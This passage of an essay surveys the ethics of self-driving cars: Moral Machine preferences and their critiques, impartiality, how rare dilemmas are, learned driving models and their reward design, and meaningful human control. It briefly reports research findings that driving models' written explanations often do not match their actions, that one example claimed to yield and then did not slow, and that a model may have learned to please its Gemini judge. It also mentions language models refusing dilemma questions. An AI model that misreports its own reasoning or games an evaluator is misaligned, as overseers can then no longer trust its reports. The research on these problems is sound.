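Because each drawing mixed several factors, the researchers averaged over many drawings to isolate the effect of each one. Their measure is a difference between two probabilities:

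strength = P(spared, with the feature) − P(spared, with its opposite)

The preference for sparing the young over the old had a strength of 0.49. In a choice between a young group and an old one, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets (0.58) and more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger.

Awad and colleagues then found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also strongly preferred to spare women and physically fit people. People in countries with a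 stronger rule of law were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally.

These differences make it hard to turn the results into weights. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Eastern cluster's preference for people who obey the law was stronger than its preference for the young. A manufacturer would have to choose between a worldwide average that matches no country's preferences exactly and weights that change when the car crosses a border.

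The sample was also self-selected. Its size makes random error very small but does not correct for who chose to take part. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the sample as conclusive, although they think it resembles the technically minded people likely to use such cars first.

### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, and they could not answer that the car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program cars, with each question covering a single factor. Roughly half had to favour one group, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

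The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The table combines their published results with figures from their supplement, as cited in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024).

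| Choice | Chose the first group when forced | Chose equality, study 1 | Chose equality, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% (disputed) |

A forced choice can therefore produce a large majority for a policy that hardly anyone wants. If people must choose between killing a man and killing a woman, most save the woman, but almost all of them would rather the car ignored the person's sex. In a third study, 993 Americans compared a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, with one that also considered age, sex and status, and 89.9% preferred the first.

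Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording still mattered, because fewer people would choose the equality option if it were described, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They also published data from a part of the website where visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should count. The middle position meant that the factor should not count at all.

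| Preference | Strength in the dilemmas | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Favour humans |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Favour more lives |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Favour the young |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | Favour legal crossing |
| High over low status | 0.35 | Equal |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | Equal |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Equal |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Equal |
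| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Equal |

The slider data came from 585,531 people, but each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, which would make preferences from the forced choices look more stable than they are.

The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. When given the option, most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The teams disagree mainly about age, where the answer depends on the method used.

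### Which way round are the figures?

The disputed entry in the earlier table matters because Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, treat the preference for saving more people as perhaps their most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray's second study as showing that, when equality was an option, 17.9% chose it and 81.6% still wanted to save more lives. According to Hölzer, these figures are reversed in the supplement, with 81.6% choosing equality.

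The other published evidence favours Paulo and Kirchmair. In the first study, 60.0% chose to save more people and 39.7% chose equality. The second study's wording made equality less attractive, so the share choosing it should have fallen. On Paulo and Kirchmair's reading, that share fell by about 22 percentage points, while on Hölzer's it rose by 42. Awad and colleagues compared the supplement's two tables and found that equality answers dropped by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, which is consistent with Paulo and Kirchmair's reading.

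Bigman and Gray also write that their results differed substantially from their first study only on lawfulness, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. They could hardly have written this if support for saving more people had fallen from 60% to 18%. In the correction's favour, Paulo and colleagues also call lawfulness the only exception to the preference for equality, which contradicts the figures they cite. Hölzer's correction is probably wrong, and anyone can check it against Bigman and Gray's public data.

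### What does equal treatment tell a car to do?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a choice, such as whether the person ahead is a man or a woman. The car still needs a further rule to decide where to go, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the options.

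Researchers asked 102 people about dilemmas involving age, sex and status, each of which included one impartial option. People chose that option 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. The popularity of staying on course gives some support to making cars brake in their lane by default, although in these dilemmas the brakes had failed.

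No single rule works in every case. Suppose a car will kill a child and her mother if it stays on course, but can save one of them by swerving left or right. A random choice among the three options would kill both a third of the time. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first discards the option that kills two people and then picks at random between the others.

The study's results on age also differ from Bigman and Gray's. Only 41% chose the impartial option between a child and an elderly person, compared with 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's studies. The sample was small and the wording different, but a legislator who wanted to follow public opinion on age could find a majority for either policy.

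### Combining opinion, theory and human rights

Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers weigh public preferences alongside moral theory, rather than follow them directly or ignore them. Their method, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, adapts John Rawls's account of moral reasoning as adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Policymakers collect public attitudes, discard those that reflect bias or poor survey design, and compare the rest with serious moral theories. The method gives public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree and less where ethicists largely agree.

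Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. As Hölzer explains their method, a policy gains support the more it matches public preferences and coheres with moral theories, and human rights come in only when these leave the matter unclear. Their main example is age. Surveys conflict, and so do theories, since Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features while a utilitarian might favour the young, who have more years to lose. The right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, then settles the matter in favour of ignoring age.

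Hölzer likes the tie-breaker because it stops a popular prejudice from becoming policy, but he finds the method underspecified because it does not explain how much public support it takes to outweigh a given theoretical objection. He also doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since the moral theories behind them may already have ruled out discrimination. Several policies may also pass every test.

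The pedestrian and cyclist example shows how serious this last problem is. Braking carried a total risk of 0.09 and swerving 0.07. Both options endanger one person outside the car, so a preference for saving more people does not help. A ban on discrimination does not help either, because the car is not considering anyone's age or sex. If the pedestrian stepped out illegally, there is a slim majority in the surveys for sparing the cyclist, who obeyed the law, but otherwise the method does not settle the choice.

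### Choosing in one second or four

Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, drivers cannot take as long as they like to decide. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück examined this difference in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). In their study, 105 people wearing headsets drove a virtual car towards two obstacles, which included objects, animals and people, and had to hit one. They had about four seconds to choose in one condition and about one second in the other.

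A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value described their choices well. Under the shorter limit, the choices became less consistent. A standard formula for choices of this kind shows what that can mean:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)/s))

V_A and V_B are the values a driver puts on the two obstacles, and s measures how erratic the driver's choices are. In an invented example, V_A exceeds V_B by 2. With s at 1, the driver spares A 88% of the time. If haste doubles s, this falls to 73%, although the driver's values have not changed. A machine that copied the hurried choices would copy some of the mistakes.

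A driving-simulator study by Siby Samuel and colleagues, *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (2020), points to a similar problem. They gave 32 drivers up to two seconds to choose between a side of a crossing with five pedestrians and a side with one or none. Drivers often failed to avoid the larger group. Their eye movements suggested that under heavy mental load they were less likely to look at both sides, so some may have hit the five pedestrians because they never saw the alternative.

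Haste may also change what people prefer. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues found that people who decided intuitively were more inclined to sacrifice the passenger than the pedestrian. People also favoured whichever role they had imagined themselves in. However, Sütfeld and colleagues compared virtual reality with text surveys in 2019, varying the time limits, and found that the method had no strong influence on the decisions.

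The preference for saving more people seems fairly robust when drivers have time to see the options. In another Osnabrück experiment, reported in *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (2019), Anja Faulhaber and colleagues had participants drive towards groups of human figures of different ages and sizes. Participants generally spared as many figures as possible, and other factors had limited influence.

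The choices people make when they have time to think are a better guide for a machine than the ones they make in a hurry. Lack of time is a reason to forgive a driver's bad decision. Designers set a car's weights months before any emergency, so they don't have this excuse. Experiments that rush participants are still useful for checking whether people would act on the principles they endorse in a survey, and for working out what a human driver would have done in the same second.

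### A majority can be wrong

The most fundamental objection to this view is that a survey can show what people prefer but not whether they ought to prefer it. Savulescu and colleagues observe that the Moral Machine did not test whether people would rather save members of their own ethnic group. Smaller studies have found that some people do discriminate by race, class or disability in such dilemmas. Nobody would program a car to do the same, even if a large majority wanted it, so people must already be applying some standard other than popularity.

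This defeats the simple version of the view, in which the car does whatever most people choose. It does less damage to the filtered version, because philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and experiments have found that the wording of a question affects their judgments too. But once experts decide which preferences to filter out, the public no longer makes the final decision, which somewhat weakens the argument from authority.

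### What the car can tell about people

Awad and colleagues assumed certainty about who was in front of the car and who would die, which they acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always determine how many people are present.

That last limitation affects even the most popular human preference, which is for saving more lives. Suppose a car detects two people on one side and one on the other, but there is a 60% chance that a parked van on the second side hides two more. The expected number of people is 2 on the first side and 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 on the second, so a car programmed to spare more people should protect the side where it detects fewer.

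Better sensors and software would weaken this objection, and may already be doing so for age. There is also good reason for a car to recognise children, because they are more likely to run into the road. A ban on using age to decide whose life counts more need not prevent a car from using it to predict movement.

### How often do dilemmas occur?

Such dilemmas do happen. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, a lorry driver lost his brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, in 2014 and had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died.

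Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. As Awad and colleagues point out, drivers who die cannot report that they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one. But death rates limit how common dilemmas can be. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. If a dilemma means that at least one person dies whatever the driver does, human drivers cannot face dilemmas more often than that. A person driving 13,500 miles a year would take about 6,000 years to drive 80 million miles. The true rate is lower still, because most fatal crashes involve no choice between victims.

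Experience with automated cars is limited evidence that such dilemmas are rare. In 2016, the Google engineer Andrew Chatham told *The Guardian* that the company's cars had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother. They had driven about 1.8 million miles by then. If an event has not occurred in N miles, its rate could be as high as about 3/N per mile, at 95% confidence. For Google's cars, that is one dilemma every 600,000 miles, which would mean more than 5 million a year across all American driving.

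The physics of stopping and steering also suggests that dilemmas will be rare. With the tyre grip assumed earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs about 0.87 s of warning to stop and about 0.71 s to move 2 m sideways, ignoring response time. Only a warning between these two times, a gap of 0.16 s, leaves the car able to steer round someone but unable to stop. The gap widens to about 0.54 s at 72 km/h, and becomes much larger if the brakes fail, as they did in Ithaca. Julian De Freitas, Andrea Censi and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that a car would also have to recognise the dilemma and have enough control to carry out its choice. They concluded that such cases should not guide engineering or policy.

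Academics often discuss these dilemmas, although they rarely occur. Martinho and colleagues found references to the trolley problem in more than half of 238 papers on the ethics of automated vehicles. In 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test in California, they found no direct discussion of such dilemmas, only indirect signs of concern. The companies wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the lack of direct discussion does not prove that they consider dilemmas unimportant.

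### Small choices, repeated millions of times

The usual reply is that a car divides risk between people even when nobody is about to die, for example when it chooses how much room to leave while overtaking a cyclist. To use invented numbers, an extra 30 cm might lower the chance of hitting the cyclist by one in 10 million and raise the chance of a crash with oncoming traffic by one in 20 million. Over 100 million overtakes a year, the extra space would prevent ten collisions with cyclists and cause five with other vehicles, even though no car in the fleet ever faced a dilemma.

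Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's designers, made this argument in 2019 using the example of bull bars, rigid metal frames on the front of some vehicles that protect the vehicle but make collisions worse for pedestrians. An individual crash may not reveal this trade-off, but accident statistics can, and European regulators restricted the bars.

This is a good answer to the claim that ethical weights hardly matter, but it does not justify relying on the Moral Machine's results. Someone who would save three people rather than one when death is certain either way has not said how many extra crashes between vehicles they would accept to protect ten cyclists. The survey in Geisslinger's thesis came closer to that question, because participants said how they would divide risk between two strangers, but the 247 participants were mostly young men.

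Even in a representative survey on overtaking, a majority might choose the setting that protects people in cars, because in most countries far more people drive than cycle regularly. Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker would probably not prevent this, because bans on discrimination cover characteristics such as age and sex but generally not how a person travels.

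## The view that the machine should learn how to act

People who answer a survey about overtaking have to put numbers on something most drivers do without thinking. A good driver gives a cyclist more room if he wobbles or has a pothole ahead of him, but she probably couldn't say how many centimetres she adds for either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of this kind of skill in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Some engineers conclude that a machine should also learn the skill from examples and practice, since nobody can write out every situation on the road in advance.

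Waymo, NVIDIA and other developers now build driving software around trained networks. Developers still set the ethical weights in these systems when they choose which driving a network copies, what it earns or loses points for in training, and when other software may override it.

### Copying drivers

In imitation learning, a network receives recordings of people driving and adjusts itself until it gives a high probability to what each driver did next. Training usually minimises

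L = −[log π(a₁|o₁) + … + log π(a_N|o_N)]

where o is what the sensors recorded at one moment, a is the driver's action, and π(a|o) is the probability the network gives to that action. Every recorded moment counts equally, so a situation influences the network in proportion to how often it occurs. If 30% of the recorded drivers pass cyclists too closely, a perfect imitator will do so about 30% of the time. Deleting the careless drivers lowers the risk to cyclists without anyone writing down a weight.

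Even a small network that learns by imitation can drive quite well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network with 68 million parameters, trained in less than a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. The network uses a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, a few points along the route. In the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim, it outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, both roughly 150 times larger, although it had been trained partly on scenes prepared for that simulator.

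The researchers had to prevent a shortcut known as the copycat problem. Most driving is uneventful, so a car's present speed is a very good guide to its speed a moment later. A network that receives the speed can score well by maintaining it, but it then brakes too late when the car in front slows down. KE:SAI therefore withheld the speed until the network had learned to interpret camera images.

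KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) points out that scoring a network by its distance from the recorded driver can also favour swerving off the road over staying in the lane at a different speed. If the recorded driver is going 50 km/h, a car that drives 10% slower is on average 4.2 m from his position over the next six seconds. A car that matches his speed but drifts steadily off the road, ending up 4 m to the side, averages only about 2 m.

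### Trial and error with a penalty for harm

In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Somebody has to write the reward. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that NVIDIA first trained by imitation and then improved with rewards, including a penalty on each trajectory that amounts to

penalty = a × (distance from the recorded path)² + b × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0) + c × jerk

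Jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes, and a, b and c are weights that the developers choose.

The collision term does not depend on how badly anyone is hurt. In the last version of the pedestrian and cyclist example, braking had a 0.9 probability of a minor collision and swerving a 0.15 probability of a more serious one. The expected collision penalty is 0.9b for braking and 0.15b for swerving, so this term strongly favours swerving, even though the total risks were nearly equal. If the harm to the cyclist doubled to 0.8, swerving would have the higher total risk (0.13 against 0.09), but the collision term would still favour it.

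Training compares several attempts at the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average, which creates a further problem when every attempt ends in a collision. Each attempt then loses the same b, so the collision term cancels out. An impact at 20 km/h scores the same on this term as one at 50 km/h, while the jerk term discourages hard braking. The distance term may compensate, because the recorded driver presumably did not crash. A developer who wants the car to make unavoidable collisions less severe would still need to add severity to the reward.

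### A model that gives reasons before it steers

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces language and driving actions. In the published tests, it received video from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. A vision encoder compresses the images, and a language model writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which define a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

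NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and 700,000 video segments with written explanations. Other AI models wrote most of the explanations. Human annotators could name only causes visible in the two seconds before the driver acted, so that the explanations did not rely on later events. They also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which is a moral filter on what the network copies.

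NVIDIA tested models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest model's predictions were 11% closer to the recorded trajectories than the smallest model's. It also compared a version that reasons before acting with a version that only outputs trajectories, in 75 difficult closed-loop scenes of 20 seconds each. Reasoning cut the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average distance between events for which the car was at fault barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

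The test is also weak evidence about evasive manoeuvres. Other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths, and NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than 4 m from its own recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. A hard swerve could easily take the car farther than that. In a separate road test, the model drove through city traffic without human intervention.

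### A fast network and a slow one

Writing the explanation takes most of the model's time. On a powerful graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 ms to get from images to a trajectory, including 70 ms to generate about 40 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Without the reasoning, it took 29 ms. If we add the earlier rough figure of 270 ms for the steering or brakes, the car in the 15 m example would hit the pedestrian at 21 km/h with reasoning and 16 km/h without.

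Other hardware can be much slower. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the public version on a compact desktop machine, where preparing the images and other inputs alone took about 250 ms. They cut total latency by up to 69%, partly by having the model write one explanation for a whole set of candidate trajectories instead of one for each.

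Developers are also shrinking the models and making them reason less often. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model for NVIDIA's in-car computer. The model is built on a 2-billion-parameter network and writes out its reasoning only when needed. Closed-loop reinforcement learning improved its simulated driving by 48.9%. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives its latency as 160 to 190 ms, which would mean an impact at 25 to 27 km/h in the same example. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, developers can use the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super as an offline teacher for models small enough to run in a car.

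Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a language model built with Google's Gemini that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the language model can prompt the car to turn round. A third network uses both outputs to predict what others will do and to generate trajectories. The cars run smaller "student" models that Waymo trains to imitate ones too large to fit on board.

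Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, illustrated why the car needs the fast network with the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car. "Milliseconds really matter," he told Understanding AI for its article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In such cases, the car probably has to act before slower reasoning in words can help. That reasoning is likely to be more useful earlier, for example to recognise a school at drop-off time and slow the car before a child appears.

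### Does the stated reason match the action?

A written explanation would make a learned driver easier to check if it described what actually determined the trajectory. NVIDIA measured part of this by checking whether the manoeuvre named in the text matched the one in the trajectory. The table shows how a 0.5-billion-parameter model changed as NVIDIA added rewards.

| Training | Quality of reasoning, out of 5 | Match between text and trajectory, out of 1 | Close encounters |
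|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved but matched the car's actions less often. Close encounters fell mostly because of the safety reward.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test using 66 driving scenes, to which an image generator added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of scenes and its planned trajectory was appropriate in 15.4%, but both were appropriate in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. If the text and trajectories were unrelated, both would be appropriate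 in about 2.6% of scenes by chance. In one scene with a cyclist, the model generated text saying that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

Foutter and colleagues also trained their own model with a reward for consistency between the scene, the explanation and the action. On about 20,000 ordinary scenes from Germany, its output was fully consistent 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories. Gemini was used both to judge these results and to label the data behind the reward, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The new model responded properly in five (7.6%) of the scenes with added hazards.

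None of the models had trained on artificial images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the hazard results as a rough signal, not a measure of driving ability. They also tested only single plans, so the car never acted on a plan or responded to the result. Even so, the scores are too low for an investigator to accept the text as a record of why a car acted.

The design of these models helps explain the mismatch. The action expert in Alpamayo-R1 has access to both the processed images and the explanation, so it can plan a trajectory from the images and make little use of the text. Jeon and colleagues found that candidate trajectories were about as varied with one shared explanation as with a separate one for each, which suggests that changing the explanation often has little effect on the trajectory.

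### Adding ethical costs to the training

In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), Li and Okhrin penalise likely harm while training their system. Their network chooses a target for the car's movement, and conventional control software carries it out. They trained and tested the system on recorded traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists, and report that it lowered ethical risk compared with other methods while maintaining driving performance.

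Their method belongs to safe reinforcement learning, which commonly takes the form

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The limit d works like the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, except that it applies to the average over many situations. A network can therefore satisfy it while exposing one person to a high risk, as long as most drives are safe.

Li and Okhrin also make the network revisit rare, high-risk moments more often. Suppose one training moment in 1,000 involves serious danger to a cyclist. If the software replays these moments 50 times as often as the others, they make up nearly 5% of the training. The replay rate therefore affects how much the network learns about protecting cyclists, so setting it is a moral choice, even though it may look purely technical.

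A different approach is to learn the ethical cost from people's judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes the reward

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

R_base covers safety rules, and R_learned comes from a network trained to predict which behaviour human annotators prefer. R_explicit can apply a stated moral theory, for example by adding a utilitarian penalty for each pedestrian hit, but it is off by default.

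In a weighted sum, a strong enough preference among the annotators can outweigh a safety rule, even though the paper calls these rules hard constraints. With these weights, a gain of 0.43 in R_learned cancels a loss of 1 in R_base. The approach also shares the problems of the Moral Machine, since people's preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. The utilitarian penalty counts only pedestrians, so it leaves out cyclists.

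### Language models and the Moral Machine

If language models help to drive cars, their answers to moral dilemmas may matter. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models and compared the strength of each preference with the human results. Commercial models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human preferences, but many models overemphasized particular principles. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

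*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the distance between models' judgments and human preferences shrinks with model size according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces it by roughly the same percentage. This is a problem for cars, because only small models fit on board. Getting close to the Moral Machine's average is a doubtful goal anyway, because its forced choices can produce majorities for policies that few people want.

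*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested models on dilemmas about self-driving cars, and some of them often refused to answer because of their safety training. A car cannot safely refuse in this way, because it keeps moving when it produces no new trajectory. A written dilemma also specifies who is on the road and who will die, so even a sensible answer is weak evidence about what a model would do with camera images.

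### Weights that nobody can read

An inspector can open the Munich planner's code and find that total risk has a weight of 0.53. A trained network has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them represents the value of a cyclist's safety. Because nobody can state how much weight the network gives that safety, the public can't easily object to it.

Testers can infer from a machine's behaviour how it weighs one person's risk against another's. Suppose a simulated car will certainly hit a pedestrian if it brakes and may hit a cyclist if it swerves, and either collision would do the same harm. If the car swerves only when the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 25%, it is behaving as if the cyclist's risk counted four times as much as the pedestrian's. But that threshold may differ at night, or for a cyclist in dark clothing, and testers can't cover every combination of conditions.

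### Too few emergencies to learn from

Serious emergencies are so rare that even large datasets contain few of them. At an average speed of 30 mph, the 80,000 hours of driving used to train Alpamayo-R1 amount to 2.4 million miles. At one road death per 80 million miles, ordinary driving over that distance would involve about 0.03 deaths. Developers can also use near misses, which are far more common, but a network trained only on recordings will get few examples of the last second before a crash.

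Developers respond by creating emergencies in simulation. Waymo (2026) has introduced a model that generates camera and lidar data. In one simulation, which starts as a real event and continues with generated images, its car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. NVIDIA's AlpaGym trains models in a simulator where their actions have consequences and other traffic reacts to the car.

Simulation is a strong answer to the shortage of data, since a developer can repeat a rare event with thousands of variations. It is less convincing on how people behave in emergencies. Whether a simulated pedestrian freezes or jumps back in fright depends on another model, which also has few real emergencies to learn from. A car could therefore learn to rely on reactions that real people do not have.

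### Drivers who set a bad example

Human drivers speed, look at their phones and make inconsistent choices under time pressure, so copying them seems a poor way to teach ethics to a machine. Filters like NVIDIA's remove the clearest misconduct but leave in habits that are legal but inconsiderate, such as passing a cyclist with the minimum legal gap.

Waymo responds that its system no longer learns mainly from people. Its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than with one. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the driverless record, and Waymo generates better alternatives, tests them in simulation and trains the system on them. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, which suggests that a learned system can drive better than the people it first learned from. This training method moves the moral standard from human drivers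 to the Critic and the training rewards, and Waymo's description does not give their weights.

Waymo also runs separate software in the car that verifies each trajectory the learned model produces. Like the method of Pek and colleagues, such a check limits a network that nobody can fully inspect. It works best when a safe alternative exists. In the pedestrian and cyclist example, braking and swerving both endanger someone, so a check that can only reject trajectories would leave the car with none to follow. An engineer therefore has to write a rule for choosing between two bad trajectories.

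## The view that a person must decide

Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners argue that a person should decide who gets hurt, or at least answer for the decision. They object to leaving the choice to a rule, such as one an engineer writes months in advance for a vehicle that must choose between two harmful paths. Much of their argument comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

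### The case against handing over the decision

One argument is that a machine cannot grasp what is at stake. The Munich planner represents the danger to a pedestrian as a number between 0 and 1, and would process that number the same way if it stood for damage to parcels. A person about to endanger someone can recognise that the other person has a life to lose, and can hesitate or refuse. On this view, people owe each other that recognition even when a machine would have made the same choice. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites the Holy See among those who hold that giving a machine control over life and death is wrong however advanced the machine is, an objection that better sensors would not answer.

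The other argument is about blame. If a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can ask him what he saw and why he fired, and can punish him. Nobody can usefully punish software. The operator may not have known what it would do, the programmer may not have foreseen the situation, and the commander may have relied on both. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The first argument is weaker in an emergency, because people don't grasp much then either. A driver who brakes for a child usually hits the pedal before she thinks about the child's life. Her defenders can say that the reflex comes from years of caring about other people, and that she will have to live with the result. But a child crossing the road has a strong reason to prefer whichever driver, human or machine, is less likely to hit him. The argument about blame is harder to dismiss, since it applies even if the machine drives better.

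### What counts as control

The campaign group Article 36 combined these concerns into a demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They built one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people are responsible for their own actions. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person controls an action if her way of deciding is one she has accepted as her own and would respond to strong reasons to act differently. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help a stranger lacks this control, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it.

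For machines, the first condition becomes tracking, which requires the machine's behaviour to vary with the human reasons that matter in the situation. The condition also covers how the machine would have behaved in different circumstances, so a good record is not enough to meet it. The system would have to detect any children near a target and hold back, and report none if there were none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It labelled the photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

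The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood what the machine could do and accepted responsibility for it. A drunk driver cannot control his car at the moment he crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will rely on automatic collision avoidance has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

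Neither condition requires anyone to approve the act when it happens. A system can meet both without following its operator's reasons, if it follows those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. Having a person present doesn't guarantee control if her job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A driverless car could therefore be under meaningful human control while a fully crewed missile battery was not.

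### Scoring a car by other people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the tracking condition into a formula. In the simplest case, where each person has one reason, a trajectory T scores

S(T) = B × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + … + wₙFₙ(T)]

F is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the trajectory satisfies one person's reason, averaged over the whole trajectory, and w is that person's weight. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when all the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is zero.

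The test case was a simulated car stuck behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h, on an empty road where solid lines forbid overtaking. The "people" were a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed. When all three were weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest of four trajectories, and staying behind scored lowest.

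That is an odd result for a method meant to represent the cyclist, and the constants in the formulas help explain it. Assuming distances in metres and times in seconds, each metre of space the cyclist loses below her threshold cuts her safety score by 18%, and each second the driver waits beyond his patience cuts his score by the same 18%. Ten seconds of excess waiting cuts the driver's score by 86%. Whoever chose the constants probably didn't mean to make a metre of the cyclist's safety margin worth a second of the driver's time. Following for too long also lowers the cyclist's own score, while a close pass is over quickly and so counts for less in the average.

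The balance factor gives the cyclist little protection. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. Unless that number is zero, it cannot change which trajectory is chosen, and a cyclist with a weight of 1% would still have almost no effect on the choice.

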